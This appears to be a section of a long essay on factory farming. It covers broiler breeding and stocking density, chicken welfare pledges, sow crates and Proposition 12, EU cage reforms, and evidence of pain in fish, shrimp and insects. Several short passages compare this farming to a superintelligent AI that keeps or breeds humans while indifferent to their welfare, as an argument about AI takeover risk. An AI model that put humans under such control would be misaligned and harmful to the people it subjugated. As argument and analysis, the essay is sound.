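The main breast muscle made up about 9% of a five-week-old chicken's weight in a strain unselected since the 1950s and nearly 18% in a modern hybrid. The muscle's fibers have grown thicker, and the small blood vessels that supply them have not always increased to match. In a disease called woody breast, fibers die and scar tissue replaces them, leaving the meat hard and lowering its price. Nobody knows how much the disease hurts the bird.

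The parents of broilers carry the same genes for growth and appetite, but they have to reach adulthood and then produce eggs for months. Zuidhof predicted from his growth curves that adults of the 2005 strain would weigh 7.1 kilograms and adults of the 1957 strain 2.4. Parent birds that ate as much as they wanted would get fat, and *Fighting Fat With Fat* reports that excess fat harms their fertility and welfare. Farmers therefore ration their feed. According to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*, this rationing has become stricter as breeders have selected for growth, and parent birds' body fat has fallen by about half in thirty years.

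Because of how breeders have changed these birds, even a farmer who cared only about the parents would have to choose between keeping them hungry and letting them become obese. By contrast, an owner could improve a caged hen's life by opening the cage. If an AI bred humans for some purpose and later came to care about them, it might likewise be unable to do much for those already alive.

### How much the crowding matters

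Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment* reports stocking densities of up to 42 kilograms of chicken per square meter on ordinary European broiler farms. If each bird weighs 2.5 kilograms, that is about 17 birds per square meter, each with just under 600 square centimeters. Broilers have more floor space than caged hens, but they are heavier, and they spend their lives on litter that gets wetter and dirtier as the flock grows. Wet litter and ammonia from droppings can burn their feet and hocks.

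Marian Dawkins, who had earlier let hens choose between a cage and an outdoor run, persuaded ten large companies to test the effects of crowding on their own farms. *Chicken welfare is influenced more by housing conditions than by stocking density* (Dawkins, Donnelly and Jones, 2004) reports on 2.7 million birds. Each company randomly assigned two houses to each of five stocking densities and otherwise farmed as usual.

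| Planned density | Birds with the best walking score | Jostles per minute | Growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kg/m² | 81% | 0.32 | 50.3 g |
| 34 kg/m² | 74% | 0.43 | 49.9 g |
| 38 kg/m² | 76% | 0.46 | 49.7 g |
| 42 kg/m² | 68% | 0.57 | 48.8 g |
| 46 kg/m² | 61% | 0.62 | 47.7 g |

Density had no significant effect on deaths, culling for bad legs, or foot and hock burns, but differences between companies affected nearly everything the researchers measured. Some companies kept their litter drier and their air cleaner, partly through better ventilation and heater placement. In the two companies that repeated the trial in different seasons, farmers cut ventilation in winter to save heat, which apparently harmed the birds more than crowding did. The share of birds with unblemished feet was 89% in summer and 72% in winter, and deaths rose from 4.2% to 5.3%.

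Dawkins and colleagues conclude that a limit on density alone could cost farmers a lot without helping chickens much. This is convincing for the densities they tested, but even the lowest was about 12 birds per square meter, so the trial can't show what chickens would gain from much more room. The researchers randomized only density, and companies that kept drier litter may also have had better managers, so the trial is weaker evidence about litter and air than about crowding.

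Crowding meat chickens is profitable for the same reason as crowding hens in cages. Raising the density from 30 to 46 kilograms of bird per square meter slowed each bird's growth by about 5% but put 53% more chicken, by weight, on the same floor.

### Slower-growing breeds

Animal welfare groups drew up the Better Chicken Commitment, also called the European Chicken Commitment in Europe, in 2017. Food companies that sign it promise to sell only chicken from slower-growing breeds, kept at no more than 30 kilograms of birds per square meter with natural light and things to peck at or perch on.

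Trials mostly find that slower-growing birds are healthier, but not in every respect. In *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics*, they walked better than fast-growing birds of about the same weight and had fewer burns on their feet and hocks, but they had more abnormalities in the growing ends of their leg bones. A newer Danish study, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* (2026), found no significant difference in leg disorders between production types. The study examined birds that had died or that farmers had killed, so it could have missed a difference in how many living birds limped.

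The evidence on disease is clearer. Faunalytics reports that in 2024, 96% of slower-growing Dutch flocks needed no antibiotics, compared with 77% of fast-growing flocks. Slower-growing flocks usually have more space too, so breed may not explain the whole difference.

Slower-growing birds also live longer, which gives them more time to suffer. Faunalytics lists 49 days for them to reach 2.8 kilograms, against 42 for the Ross 308. Their average day would have to be at least 14% less bad for them to suffer less in total. Schuck-Paim and Alonso, who count hours in pain, estimate that the Commitment spares each broiler about 33 hours of disabling pain, roughly two-thirds of the total. Even if the true reduction is only half as large, it easily outweighs the extra week.

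Wageningen University's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system on economics* estimates that a kilogram of chicken meat would cost an average of €2.84 to produce across six countries, instead of €2.37, an increase of 19%. A study commissioned by the European poultry industry put the increase at 37.5%, according to Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Forse kostenstijging voor kip door ECC welzijnsnormen*. One of its researchers said that earlier studies had overlooked how much less meat slower-growing birds yield. The Wageningen researchers also counted costs per kilogram of meat, so this can't be the whole explanation. They assumed that farmers would still send some of each flock to slaughter early to make room for the rest, which the Commitment discourages. Without this early slaughter, their estimate for Dutch farms rises from 20% to 27%. Slower-growing birds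 also eat more, and greenhouse gas emissions per kilogram of meat would rise by 11%.

### The Commitment in 2026

Companies had until 2026 to keep their promises, and most have not changed the breed. The farm animal charity Compassion in World Farming tracks 107 of the largest European signatories. According to its latest report, as described in Ethical Marketing News' *ChickenTrack 2025 Shows Steady Progress on Broiler Welfare*, 36 had moved less than 10% of their chicken to slower-growing breeds, and 17 had moved none. The British supermarket Waitrose went from 14% to 100% in one year, so the change is possible for a company that wants to make it.

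The British fast-food chains that dropped their pledges, KFC and Burger King among them, were leaving this Commitment. They withdrew 18 brands in February 2026 and objected particularly to having to use only slower-growing breeds, according to Poultry News. The campaign group The Humane League UK compares British chicken farming before and after the campaign:

| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower-growing breeds | 4–5% of birds | about 10% |
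| Usual density | 38 kg/m² | 30 kg/m² for about 80% of production |
| Natural light and enrichment | very few birds | about 95% |
| Broilers killed per year | about 1 billion | over 1.2 billion |

Cost alone doesn't explain why companies accepted more space but not a different bird. In Wageningen's figures for Dutch farms, higher housing and labor costs, due mainly to the lower density, add more than the extra feed does. Lowering the density cost British farms less because they started from a lower density than Dutch ones. Another reason, according to McKenna, is that the whole industry, from feed deliveries to slaughter machinery, depends on every bird growing to the same size at the same speed. Shoppers have also put little pressure on companies. In a survey of 754 people by The Humane League UK, most said they cared about chicken welfare, but far fewer knew that fast-growing breeds existed.

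Other countries have gone further. Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens* reports that about 55 to 60% of Dutch broilers and 25% of Danish ones are slower-growing. Nine Danish parties have pledged to work toward banning fast-growing breeds, according to Restaurant Online's *Denmark is moving to ban frankenchickens. UK food businesses should take note* (2026). England arguably has such a ban already, because its 2007 regulations allow farmers to keep animals only if they can expect the animals' genes and bodies not to harm the animals' health or welfare. Bowles complains in *Bred to suffer* (2026) that nobody has properly enforced the regulations.

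### Which harms breeders correct without outside pressure

Early breeders selected for weight and feed use because these were easy to measure and strongly inherited. Better statistical methods later let breeders select for many traits at once, so they could choose which side effects to correct.

Selection for growth had made broilers fatter, and since fat sells for little and wastes feed, breeders began selecting against it early. Zuidhof's 2005 birds had less belly fat for their weight than the 1978 strain. Breeders have also selected against ascites and deformed leg bones for decades, by measuring the oxygen in birds' blood and x-raying their legs. A broiler that dies of heart failure at five weeks has eaten most of its feed and earns the farmer nothing, and one that can't reach the feeder stops growing. Public criticism probably encouraged the work on legs, but breeders had a financial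 reason for it anyway.

A bird that limps but still eats sells for about the same price as one that walks normally. In 2008, after years of such selection, more than a quarter of the British birds still walked badly. The hunger of the parent birds, which costs farmers nothing, got worse.

Breeders may give more weight to health in the future, including sound legs, because they have little left to gain from faster growth. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that broilers growing at the apparent biological limit would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than today's and use 8% less feed energy. But breeders are unlikely to slow growth by choice, since by the same calculation a bird that took 56 days to reach that weight would need 27% more feed energy.

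## The breeding sow in a crate, and the laws against close confinement

Pig breeders have selected sows for larger litters, much as chicken breeders selected broilers for faster growth. Danish crossbred sows averaged 14.6 piglets per litter in 2004 and 18.0 in 2016, as Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues report in EFSA's opinion *Welfare of pigs on farm* (2022). Some sows now have more piglets than working teats. Sows have also grown much larger over the past forty years, yet most still spend at least part of their lives in crates too narrow to turn around in.

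A gestation crate, also called a sow stall, holds one pregnant sow. It is typically about 2 meters long and 0.7 meters wide, with a trough at the front, a gate at the back and a slatted concrete floor that lets droppings fall through. It seldom has bedding. A farrowing crate holds a sow while she gives birth (farrows) and nurses. It is just as long but only 0.45 to 0.65 meters wide, and some have bars across the top to stop the sow from climbing out. The crate stands in a pen of 3.7 to 5.2 square meters, most of which only the piglets can reach.

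A sow comes into heat four to seven days after her piglets leave, and the farmer inseminates her again. Pregnancy lasts about 115 days. In the European Union, farmers can use gestation crates only until four weeks after insemination, and they usually wean piglets at 28 days instead of the 21 common in the Americas. With five days between weaning and insemination, the two cycles look like this:

| Stage | Crates throughout | Minimum EU rules |
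|---|---|---|
| Weaning to insemination | 5 days, gestation crate | 5 days, gestation crate |
| First four weeks of pregnancy | 28 days, gestation crate | 28 days, gestation crate |
| Middle of pregnancy | 80 days, gestation crate | 80 days, group pen |
| Last week of pregnancy | 7 days, farrowing crate | 7 days, farrowing crate |
| Nursing | 21 days, farrowing crate | 28 days, farrowing crate |
| Time in crates | 141 of 141 days | 68 of 148 days |

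An average sow goes through the cycle five or six times. Under the EU's minimum rules, she can still spend 46% of each cycle in crates. Some countries are stricter. The Netherlands allows gestation crates for only four days after insemination, and Sweden allows them only during insemination.

### Bar-biting, hunger and weak bones

Many crated sows repeatedly bite the bars or chew with nothing in their mouths. Schuck-Paim and Alonso (2022), in *Productivity of mother pigs is lower, and mortality greater*, cite studies that link gestation crates to more of this behavior, and to pressure sores, poorer heart function and weaker immune systems.

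Hunger seems to cause much of the biting. Pregnant sows get fat if they eat as much as they want, so farmers ration their feed, as they do for the parents of broilers. In 1987, Michael Appleby and Alistair Lawrence gave tethered young sows different amounts of food, and repetitive behavior developed mainly in those on small rations. A sow may therefore bite the bars more because she is hungry than because she wants to get out. Moving her to a group pen on the same ration would leave her just as hungry. Nielsen and colleagues include prolonged hunger among the main welfare problems of pregnant sows.

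The effect on muscles and bones is easier to attribute to the crate. In 1996, Jeremy Marchant and Donald Broom compared sows kept in crates with sows kept in groups. The crated sows had less muscle, and their leg bones were about two-thirds as strong. This weakness shows how little the sows had moved, though it doesn't necessarily mean they were in pain.

Group housing has its own problems. Sows that don't know each other fight to establish rank. In some group systems, the farmer mixes the sows once and keeps the group unchanged until they are due to give birth. In others, newly inseminated sows join and heavily pregnant ones leave every week, which restarts the fighting. These groups are usually large, though, so weaker sows have more room to get away.

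Much also depends on the feeding system. If a machine drops feed on the floor, the sows compete fiercely for it, and some get thin while others get fat. An electronic feeding station lets in one sow at a time, identifies her by an ear tag and gives her an individual ration. The sows waiting outside can hear her eating, which makes them more eager to get in.

The strongest argument against the gestation crate is that farmers can reduce fighting while still keeping sows in groups, but they can't let a sow walk unless they take her out of the crate. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that special pens for mixing sows, better layouts and good feeding can ease the problems of grouping at any stage. Bedding and cleaner floors would make a crate more comfortable to lie in, but the sow still couldn't turn around or explore.

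### The producers' case for gestation crates

American producers argue that crates prevent fighting and make it easier to notice a sick sow. According to the National Pork Producers Council, their trade group, housing without crates "increases sow mortality, reduces litter sizes, and reduces productivity". Schuck-Paim and Alonso tested the claims about deaths and productivity with industry data from 17 countries for 2015 to 2019. They put the countries in three groups:

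- gestation crates are the norm (the United States, Canada and Brazil);
- farmers can use them for up to four weeks after insemination (12 EU countries);
- the law bans them (Sweden and the United Kingdom).

In the countries where crates are the norm, significantly more sows died each year than in the European countries that restrict them, and farmers sold significantly fewer pigs per sow. The European farmers sold more pigs per sow even though they weaned piglets later, which leaves time for fewer litters.

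This comparison doesn't show that removing crates makes sows healthier. The three countries with crates are all in the Americas, where breeds, climate and farm sizes differ from Europe's, as Schuck-Paim and Alonso acknowledge. Their statistical test also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats each country's yearly figures as separate observations, although one year's results are likely to resemble the next's. But the producers claimed that group housing necessarily leads to more deaths and fewer pigs, and a dozen countries that do well with it refute that.

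Crates could still be more profitable even if each sow produces no more pigs in them, because the owner, as with caged hens, cares about the output of the whole building. A crate of 2 by 0.7 meters takes up 1.4 square meters, while EU rules generally require 2.25 square meters per sow in a group, or 61% more.

### Crushed piglets

The farrowing crate has a better justification, because limiting the sow's movement makes her less likely to crush her piglets. A sow can weigh more than a hundred times as much as a newborn piglet, and she may crush it when she lies down or rolls over. On intensive farms, 5 to 25% of piglets die before weaning, and crushing causes 20 to 40% of those deaths, according to *The Effect of Lift Crates on Piglet Survival Rate*. This means that 1 to 10% of all piglets born on these farms are crushed, mostly in the first three days.

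The crate also frustrates the sow when she has a strong urge to build a nest. The floor is usually slatted, and farmers seldom provide straw because it would block the slats. *Freedom to Move* adds that crated sows often get shoulder sores and can't choose a nest site or defecate away from where they lie. Some of this frustration may also harm the piglets. Nielsen and colleagues cite studies in which crated sows were more restless and more aggressive toward their young than loose sows.

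A possible compromise is a crate that opens after the most dangerous days for the piglets. EFSA's experts estimated that piglets would survive as well as with a permanent crate if it stayed closed for seven days after birth and the sow then had about 4.3 to 6.3 square meters. Their 90% uncertainty range for the closed period was 3.4 to 16 days. If the seven-day estimate is right, the last three of the four weeks that a European sow spends nursing in a crate do not improve her piglets' survival. Permanent crating does save the farmer floor space, since pens with opening crates typically cover 5.5 to 7.5 square meters.

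Norway, Sweden and Switzerland prohibit farrowing crates, and farmers there use open pens, some with rails or sloping walls that give piglets a safe place when the sow lies down. Piglet deaths in these pens rise if the sow has less than 6.6 square meters, but more space than that doesn't reduce them. According to Compassion in Food Business' *EFSA publishes comprehensive opinion on pig welfare* (2022), EFSA recommended against keeping sows in either type of crate, though its experts expect staff and sows on an average farm to need at least six months to adapt.

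Larger litters make this change harder. When a sow has more piglets than teats, farmers move some to another sow or raise them without a mother. One commercial system keeps 7 to 12 piglets in a plastic box measuring 1.34 by 0.82 meters, which can sit above the farrowing crates to save space. Smaller litters would help both the sow and her piglets, but farmers would have fewer pigs to sell.

### Proposition 12 and the Supreme Court

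The United States has no federal law against keeping sows or hens in cages on farms, so campaigners have worked state by state, often through ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a law. In 2016, 78% of voters in Massachusetts backed limits on confinement. In 2018, 63% of Californians voted for Proposition 12, which covers breeding pigs, laying hens and calves raised for veal. The California law requires that a pregnant sow have at least 24 square feet (2.2 square meters) and be able to lie down, stand up, stretch her limbs and turn around.

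Proposition 12 applies to meat and eggs sold in California, wherever the animals lived, so a farmer in Iowa can't use pork from crated sows to undercut Californian farmers in their own state. But the law exempts sows from five days before they are due until they finish nursing, so the farrowing crate remains legal.

California buys nearly all its pork from other states, and pork producers argued in court that its voters were in effect regulating farms elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote the main opinion, which held that a state can set rules for goods sold within its borders if it treats its own producers and outsiders alike. The case was about trade between states, so the Court didn't have to decide what the law does for pigs. *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a campaign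 fact sheet from Animal Wellness Action and Center for Humane Economy, counts 23 challenges to this and similar laws that the producers and their allies had lost by then.

The producers then turned to Congress. In 2025, Representative Ashley Hinson introduced the Save Our Bacon Act to stop states from imposing such conditions on meat from elsewhere. The House of Representatives passed nearly the same text in 2026 as part of its Farm Bill, according to the campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*. The Senate's draft and the package that negotiators agreed on in December both left it out, according to Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026). The group counts this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override the state laws through Congress.

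More than 5,300 farmers and producers opposed the override. Some may have done so out of concern for pigs, but many also had a financial reason to defend Proposition 12, because farmers who have already built group pens can sell to California, often at a higher price.

### What companies promised

Campaigners have also pressured companies that buy pork and eggs. In 2012 McDonald's promised that within ten years its American pork would come from farms that didn't keep pregnant sows in gestation crates. In 2022 the investor Carl Icahn complained that suppliers still crated sows for the first weeks of pregnancy, and tried to put two allies on the company's board. Shareholders voted heavily against them. McDonald's did keep its promise to use only cage-free eggs in the United States, ahead of its 2025 deadline.

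Over 45% of American pork now comes from farms without gestation crates, according to Animal Wellness Action and Center for a Humane Economy. California and Massachusetts buy only about 6% of the country's pork, so their sales laws can't explain most of this. Bans on gestation crates in nine other states and buyers' promises probably account for some of the rest. The figure may also overstate the change, because producers often call a farm crate-free even if they crate sows until a test confirms pregnancy, as McDonald's suppliers do.

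### Europe's missed deadline

The EU acted earlier and went further than the United States, banning battery cages from 2012 and limiting gestation crates from 2013. Campaigners then petitioned to end cages altogether. The European Commission's *End the Cage Age*, named after the petition, reports 1,397,113 signatures. In June 2021 the Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it never proposed one.

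The petition's organizers sued, and on November 25, 2026, five years after the Commission made its promise, they won. According to the General Court of the European Union's *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026), the Commission had to set a new timetable as long as it still intended to act, but the judgment doesn't require a ban.

By then the Commission had set new dates for some animals, and it intends to propose rules for hens and broilers by the end of 2026 and for pigs by the middle of 2027, including a move from crates to pens. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026) notes that rabbits, calves, ducks, geese and quail still have no timetable. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that a leaked draft would give producers 12 years, or until about 2040, to abandon cages, although the Commission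 expects the change to add less than a cent to the cost of an egg.

In late 2026 the situation is as follows:

| | Laying hens | Pregnant sows | Sows with piglets |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 65.5% outside cages in 2025; only furnished cages legal | gestation crates for up to four weeks after insemination | over 90% give birth in crates, by a campaigner's estimate |
| United Kingdom | government plans to end furnished cages by January 2032 | gestation crates illegal since 1999 | about 40% outdoors |
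| United States | about 47% cage-free; no federal ban | over 45% of pork from farms without gestation crates; 11 states ban them | farrowing crates legal even under Proposition 12 |

The British plan isn't final either. A trade agreement now being negotiated could also oblige the United Kingdom to follow some future EU rules on animal welfare, according to Adams's *EU publishes livestock strategy*, written for British farmers' unions.

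### Who had the votes and the money

Hens and sows got more room because people who would never live in a cage cared about them and could vote, sue, sign petitions and choose what to buy. The animals could do none of this themselves, so what they got depended on what people noticed and were willing to pay for.

Proposition 12 addresses a sow's inability to turn around, which is easy for people to imagine. It does nothing about the hunger of pregnant sows, which is less visible and may be as bad. Farrowing crates are still allowed in most places, and people see a reason for them because piglets are at risk. Quail and rabbits have fewer defenders than hens, which may help explain why no date has been set for ending their confinement.

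These reforms complicate step 3 of the argument, that a powerful agent attends to welfare only where it affects output. Producers mostly behaved that way, but other humans had power over them and cared somewhat about the animals. Many Californians who voted for Proposition 12 had presumably bought cheap eggs and pork, so even slight concern achieved a good deal. Humans kept by an indifferent optimizer would need an outsider that cared about them and was strong enough to restrain the AI. If a single superintelligence had no rivals, there would be no such outsider. If several AIs shared power, one that cared slightly about humans might restrain the others, as Californian voters restrained pork producers.

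### Pig towers and machines that watch pigs

The reforms have also not reached most of the world's pigs. China raises about half of them, and companies there have begun building multi-story farms to save land and keep out diseases such as African swine fever. A 26-story pig farm opened in Ezhou in 2022. The country's largest producer, Muyuan, keeps more than 3 million pigs in 30 buildings, according to *AI Could Make Animal Exploitation Even Harder to End* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026), a newsletter that opposes animal farming.

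That is about 100,000 pigs per building. If one worker spent a minute looking at each pig, checking them all once would take 208 eight-hour days. Muyuan reportedly uses AI robots to monitor the pigs' health instead.

Some of these systems use microphones to detect coughing, an early sign of lung disease, and others use cameras to spot lame pigs or the lowered tails that often precede an outbreak of tail-biting. In 2022 Elodie Briefer of the University of Copenhagen and her colleagues published a study of 7,414 calls from 411 pigs. They recorded the pigs in good and bad situations, such as nursing and castration, and trained a neural network to tell from the calls which kind of situation a pig was in. It was right 92% of the time. The researchers decided which situations were good or bad, so the network learned their judgment of the pigs' feelings, though few people would dispute that judgment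 in the case of castration.

To find out whether a detection system makes pigs better off, researchers would have to install it in some barns and not in others, then compare how many pigs got sick or injured and how quickly someone treated them. A high detection rate isn't evidence of either outcome. *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* (Payne, 2026) reports that new technology can detect pain in farm animals, but critics think it may support the industry more than improve it.

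The critics' worry is reasonable because the farmer decides which alarms to act on. A company can lose thousands of pigs when a respiratory disease spreads through a building, so it will pay for a system that detects the first coughs. An alarm for bar-biting would go off all day in a barn full of hungry, crated sows, and stopping the biting would require different feed or housing.

The recordings would help pigs more if people outside the company could see them. The Commission's plans for hens and pigs include measuring welfare indicators on farms, and cameras could do this more cheaply and more often than inspectors. A regulator could then see how many sows were lame or biting the bars, including those whose condition didn't cost the farmer any money.

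## Farmed fish, shrimp and insects

Hardly anyone doubts that a crated sow can suffer. People farm fish, shrimp and insects in far larger numbers, and scientists still disagree about whether these animals can feel anything. The argument from factory farming applies to them only if they are sentient.

Nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, so researchers look for signs that an injury does more than set off a reflex. A person who touches a hot stove pulls away before feeling pain, so an animal that pulls away may feel nothing. An animal could also have nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage, without being sentient.

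### Pain in fish

*Fish welfare in a changing world* (Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for pain in fish. Some species have nociceptors that respond to pressure, heat and harmful chemicals much as those of mammals do. Fish injected with acid or other irritants may breathe faster, move less and stop eating. Painkillers such as morphine reduce these changes, and larger doses reduce them more. Fish also learn to prefer places where they have had pain relief, and to react with fear to a light or sound that regularly comes before an electric shock.

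Critics such as Brian Key and James Rose argue that conscious pain requires a cerebral cortex, which fish lack. Rey Planellas and colleagues reply that the fish pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex, takes part in memory and emotion. Birds also challenge the critics' argument, because most scientists consider them sentient although they have no layered cortex. But Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) note in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* that the matching part of a bird's brain has connections like those of a mammal's cortex, while nothing in a fish's brain closely resembles the cortex.

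Behavior is better evidence of feeling than anatomy is, because nobody knows which brain structures feeling requires. According to *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)*, an EFSA panel concluded that some fish have brain structures "potentially capable of experiencing pain and fear". The caution about "some fish" is justified because researchers have repeated very few of the studies in other species. The results may not apply, for example, to the billions of pond loach on Chinese farms.

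### Eight criteria for octopuses, crabs and shrimp

Birch and colleagues, a team at the London School of Economics, wrote their review for the British government, which was deciding whether animal welfare law should cover these animals. They drew on more than 300 studies and asked whether each group of animals met eight criteria:

1. It has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
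3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anesthetics or the animal's own brain chemicals change its response to harm.
5. It weighs avoiding harm against gaining a reward.
6. It guards or tends the injured part of its body.
7. It learns to link harm with a signal, or learns new ways to avoid it.
8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers or anesthetics.

No single criterion proves sentience. High confidence that a group meets three counts as substantial evidence, five as strong and seven as very strong.

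| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | substantial |
| Penaeid shrimp, including whiteleg shrimp | 1 | below the lowest grade |

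The review didn't grade fish, but the experiments that Rey Planellas and colleagues describe are relevant to at least seven of the criteria, all except wound tending.

Robert Elwood, a Belfast biologist whose laboratory did many of the crustacean experiments, describes them in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025). Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells, and Elwood's team wired some shells to give electric shocks. Crabs put up with stronger shocks before leaving a kind of shell they liked than a kind they disliked, and fewer left when the water smelled of a predator. A reflex wouldn't depend on the quality of the shell or the risk outside. In another experiment, shore crabs could hide from bright light in either of two shelters, one of which gave shocks. After two bad experiences, most tended to choose the other.

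Not every result supports the idea that crabs feel pain. Early studies suggested that morphine dulled crabs' responses to shocks, but later ones found that it only made the crabs move less. Elwood concedes that researchers would have counted a real painkilling effect as evidence for pain.

The disagreement that matters most for farming began with an experiment on glass prawns, which groomed and rubbed an antenna after researchers brushed it with acid or caustic soda. They did so less if the antenna had first received a local anesthetic. Puri and Faulkes (2010) brushed similar chemicals on the antennae of three other species and saw no extra grooming. Elwood, whose laboratory did the prawn study, objects that they used unsuitable statistics and only 17 to 24 animals per analysis, compared with 144 in the prawn study. He is right that such a small study could easily miss an effect. Still, one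 of the three species was a penaeid shrimp, and few other studies have tested that family directly.

A low rating in the review means that the evidence is thin, not that the animal probably feels nothing. Scientists have studied octopuses intensively but have hardly studied penaeid shrimp. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Browning, Burn and colleagues, 2025) still found little evidence either way on these shrimp. Yet farms raise very few octopuses and about 167 billion whiteleg shrimp a year, an estimate from *Non-Invasive Methods for Assessing the Welfare of Farmed White-Leg Shrimp (Penaeus vannamei)* (Pedrazzani, Cozer and colleagues, 2023).

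### Salmon cages and shrimp ponds

Farmed salmon spend their first months in tanks on land and then grow to full size in net cages at sea. Norway, the largest producer, allows up to 25 kilograms of fish per cubic meter. At that limit, a 5-kilogram salmon has 200 liters of water, about as much as a large bathtub holds.

Sea lice, parasites that eat the salmon's skin and blood, thrive in crowded cages. Farmers often remove the lice by pumping the salmon through warm water, but this also harms the fish. In a Norwegian experiment published in 2019, researchers suddenly moved salmon into water at 28°C or more, and the fish raced about, shook their heads and hit the tank walls.

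According to the Norwegian Veterinary Institute, about 15 to 17% of salmon in the country's sea cages died each year from 2022 to 2024. That is far more than the 5% of American broilers that died before slaughter in the late 1990s, but salmon live much longer. Their weekly death rate is about 0.3%, less than half the broilers' rate.

Norwegian farms stun salmon before killing them, but in much of the world farmed fish die in air or in a slurry of ice and water, which can take many minutes. If fish feel pain, these slow deaths may be among the worst harms in aquaculture and among the easiest to prevent, since stunning equipment already exists for several species.

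Shrimp can become stressed and eat one another when farmers stock them too densely. Crowding, warmth and dirty water also encourage diseases such as white spot, which can kill shrimp in huge numbers. Farmers have a financial reason to prevent such losses, as they do with chickens, but less reason to care how shrimp die at slaughter. Browning and colleagues report that ice water slows the animals' hearts, but nobody knows whether it makes them unconscious or only unable to move. Boiling probably kills small shrimp in under ten seconds, while larger crustaceans can take minutes to die.

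### Cutting off eyestalks

Female shrimp often breed slowly in captivity. Glands in their eyestalks release hormones that hold back egg development, as *Reproductive Ability Disparity in the Pacific Whiteleg Shrimp (Penaeus vannamei)* explains. Many hatcheries therefore cut off or crush one eyestalk, and sometimes both, to make the females lay sooner.

Whiteleg shrimp recoil when an eyestalk is removed, and a local anesthetic weakens the reaction. Another species flicks its tail and rubs the wound, but does so less when given an anesthetic. The operation also kills some animals. In studies cited by *Gonadal Development and Its Influencing Factors in the Red Swamp Crayfish*, 7.5% of breeding crayfish died after losing one eyestalk and 15% after losing both.

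Zacarias and colleagues tested breeding without the operation in trials published in 2019 and 2021. According to Browning and colleagues, intact females reproduced better, and their offspring were hardier and less likely to die. If this holds on commercial farms, hatcheries are injuring shrimp for no benefit. An optimizer indifferent to the shrimp would stop once it knew this, and a superintelligence would probably find out sooner than a hatchery would. A hatchery that already gets enough eggs may see little reason to experiment, so a harmful practice can continue after it is no longer useful.

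### Insects

In 1984 Craig Eisemann and colleagues argued that insects probably don't feel pain. One of their examples, which *Organic Edible Insects* retells, was a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it. This shows that injury doesn't always change an insect's behavior, but not that insects never feel pain.

In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the London review, applied its eight criteria to insects. Adult flies and cockroaches met six, which counts as strong evidence of pain. Adult crickets and their relatives met fewer, but enough for substantial evidence. The evidence is weaker for larvae, the stage at which farmers usually kill mealworms and black soldier flies. The biologist Shelley Adamo has pointed out that robots can reproduce some of the behavior taken as a sign of pain in insects. This is a fair objection to any single criterion, though a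 robot built to imitate pain is weak evidence about whether insects feel it.

The European Union's general directive on farm animals excludes insects. *Identification of Legal Barriers to the Rearing and Processing of Insects* suggests that the most productive rearing conditions probably meet insects' needs anyway. The same idea failed for hens, because farmers crowd them beyond the point where each hen lays best. It is more plausible for larvae that crowd together in nature, but it needs to be tested in each species. According to *Chains of Commerce*, trial and error on cricket farms has already killed millions of animals, some of them raised on unsuitable feed.

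Insect farming is now in trouble for reasons unrelated to welfare. Bambridge-Sutton (*Insect protein*, 2026) blames high costs, weak demand and consumer disgust. The large French producer Ÿnsect has collapsed. Another French producer, Innovafeed, raised €51 million while cutting 60 jobs (FW.MEDIA, *INNOVAFEED lève 51 millions d'euros tout en supprimant 60 postes*, 2026). In Lithuania, Divaks went bankrupt after planning a €67 million factory (LRT, *67 mln. eurų vertės vabzdžių baltymų gamyklą planavusi bendrovė „Divaks“ bankrutuoja*, June 2026). The mealworm company Invers was in receivership by December (Boursorama, *La start-up Invers, spécialisée dans les vers de farine, en redressement judiciaire*, 2026).

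Some insect companies are still growing. Volare opened a €15 million factory in October, according to Tech.eu's *Volare opens €15M 10,000 m² insect protein factory* (2026). But other companies' failures may give researchers time to learn more about insects before farms multiply, as fish and shrimp farms already have.

### Why farming grew before anyone studied the question

Farms were already killing billions of fish a year in 1990, but according to Rey Planellas and colleagues, fish scientists didn't begin concerted work on welfare until this century. A 2008 study of glass prawns was the first experiment to investigate whether decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimp and their relatives) might feel pain.

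The notation used earlier helps to explain the delay. Let *p* be the probability that an animal is sentient. A producer who gives weight *w* to its welfare would try to maximize

output + *w* × *p* × (the animal's welfare if it is sentient).

If *w* is zero, *p* makes no difference to any decision, so the producer has no reason to spend money finding it out. Research on farming methods often fits this pattern. Browning and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed crabs' claws and legs to make them molt sooner. The researchers recorded molting, growth and deaths, but not welfare. *Organic Edible Insects* notes that several studies have tested how slaughter methods affect insect products, but none has looked specifically for a fast and potentially painless method.

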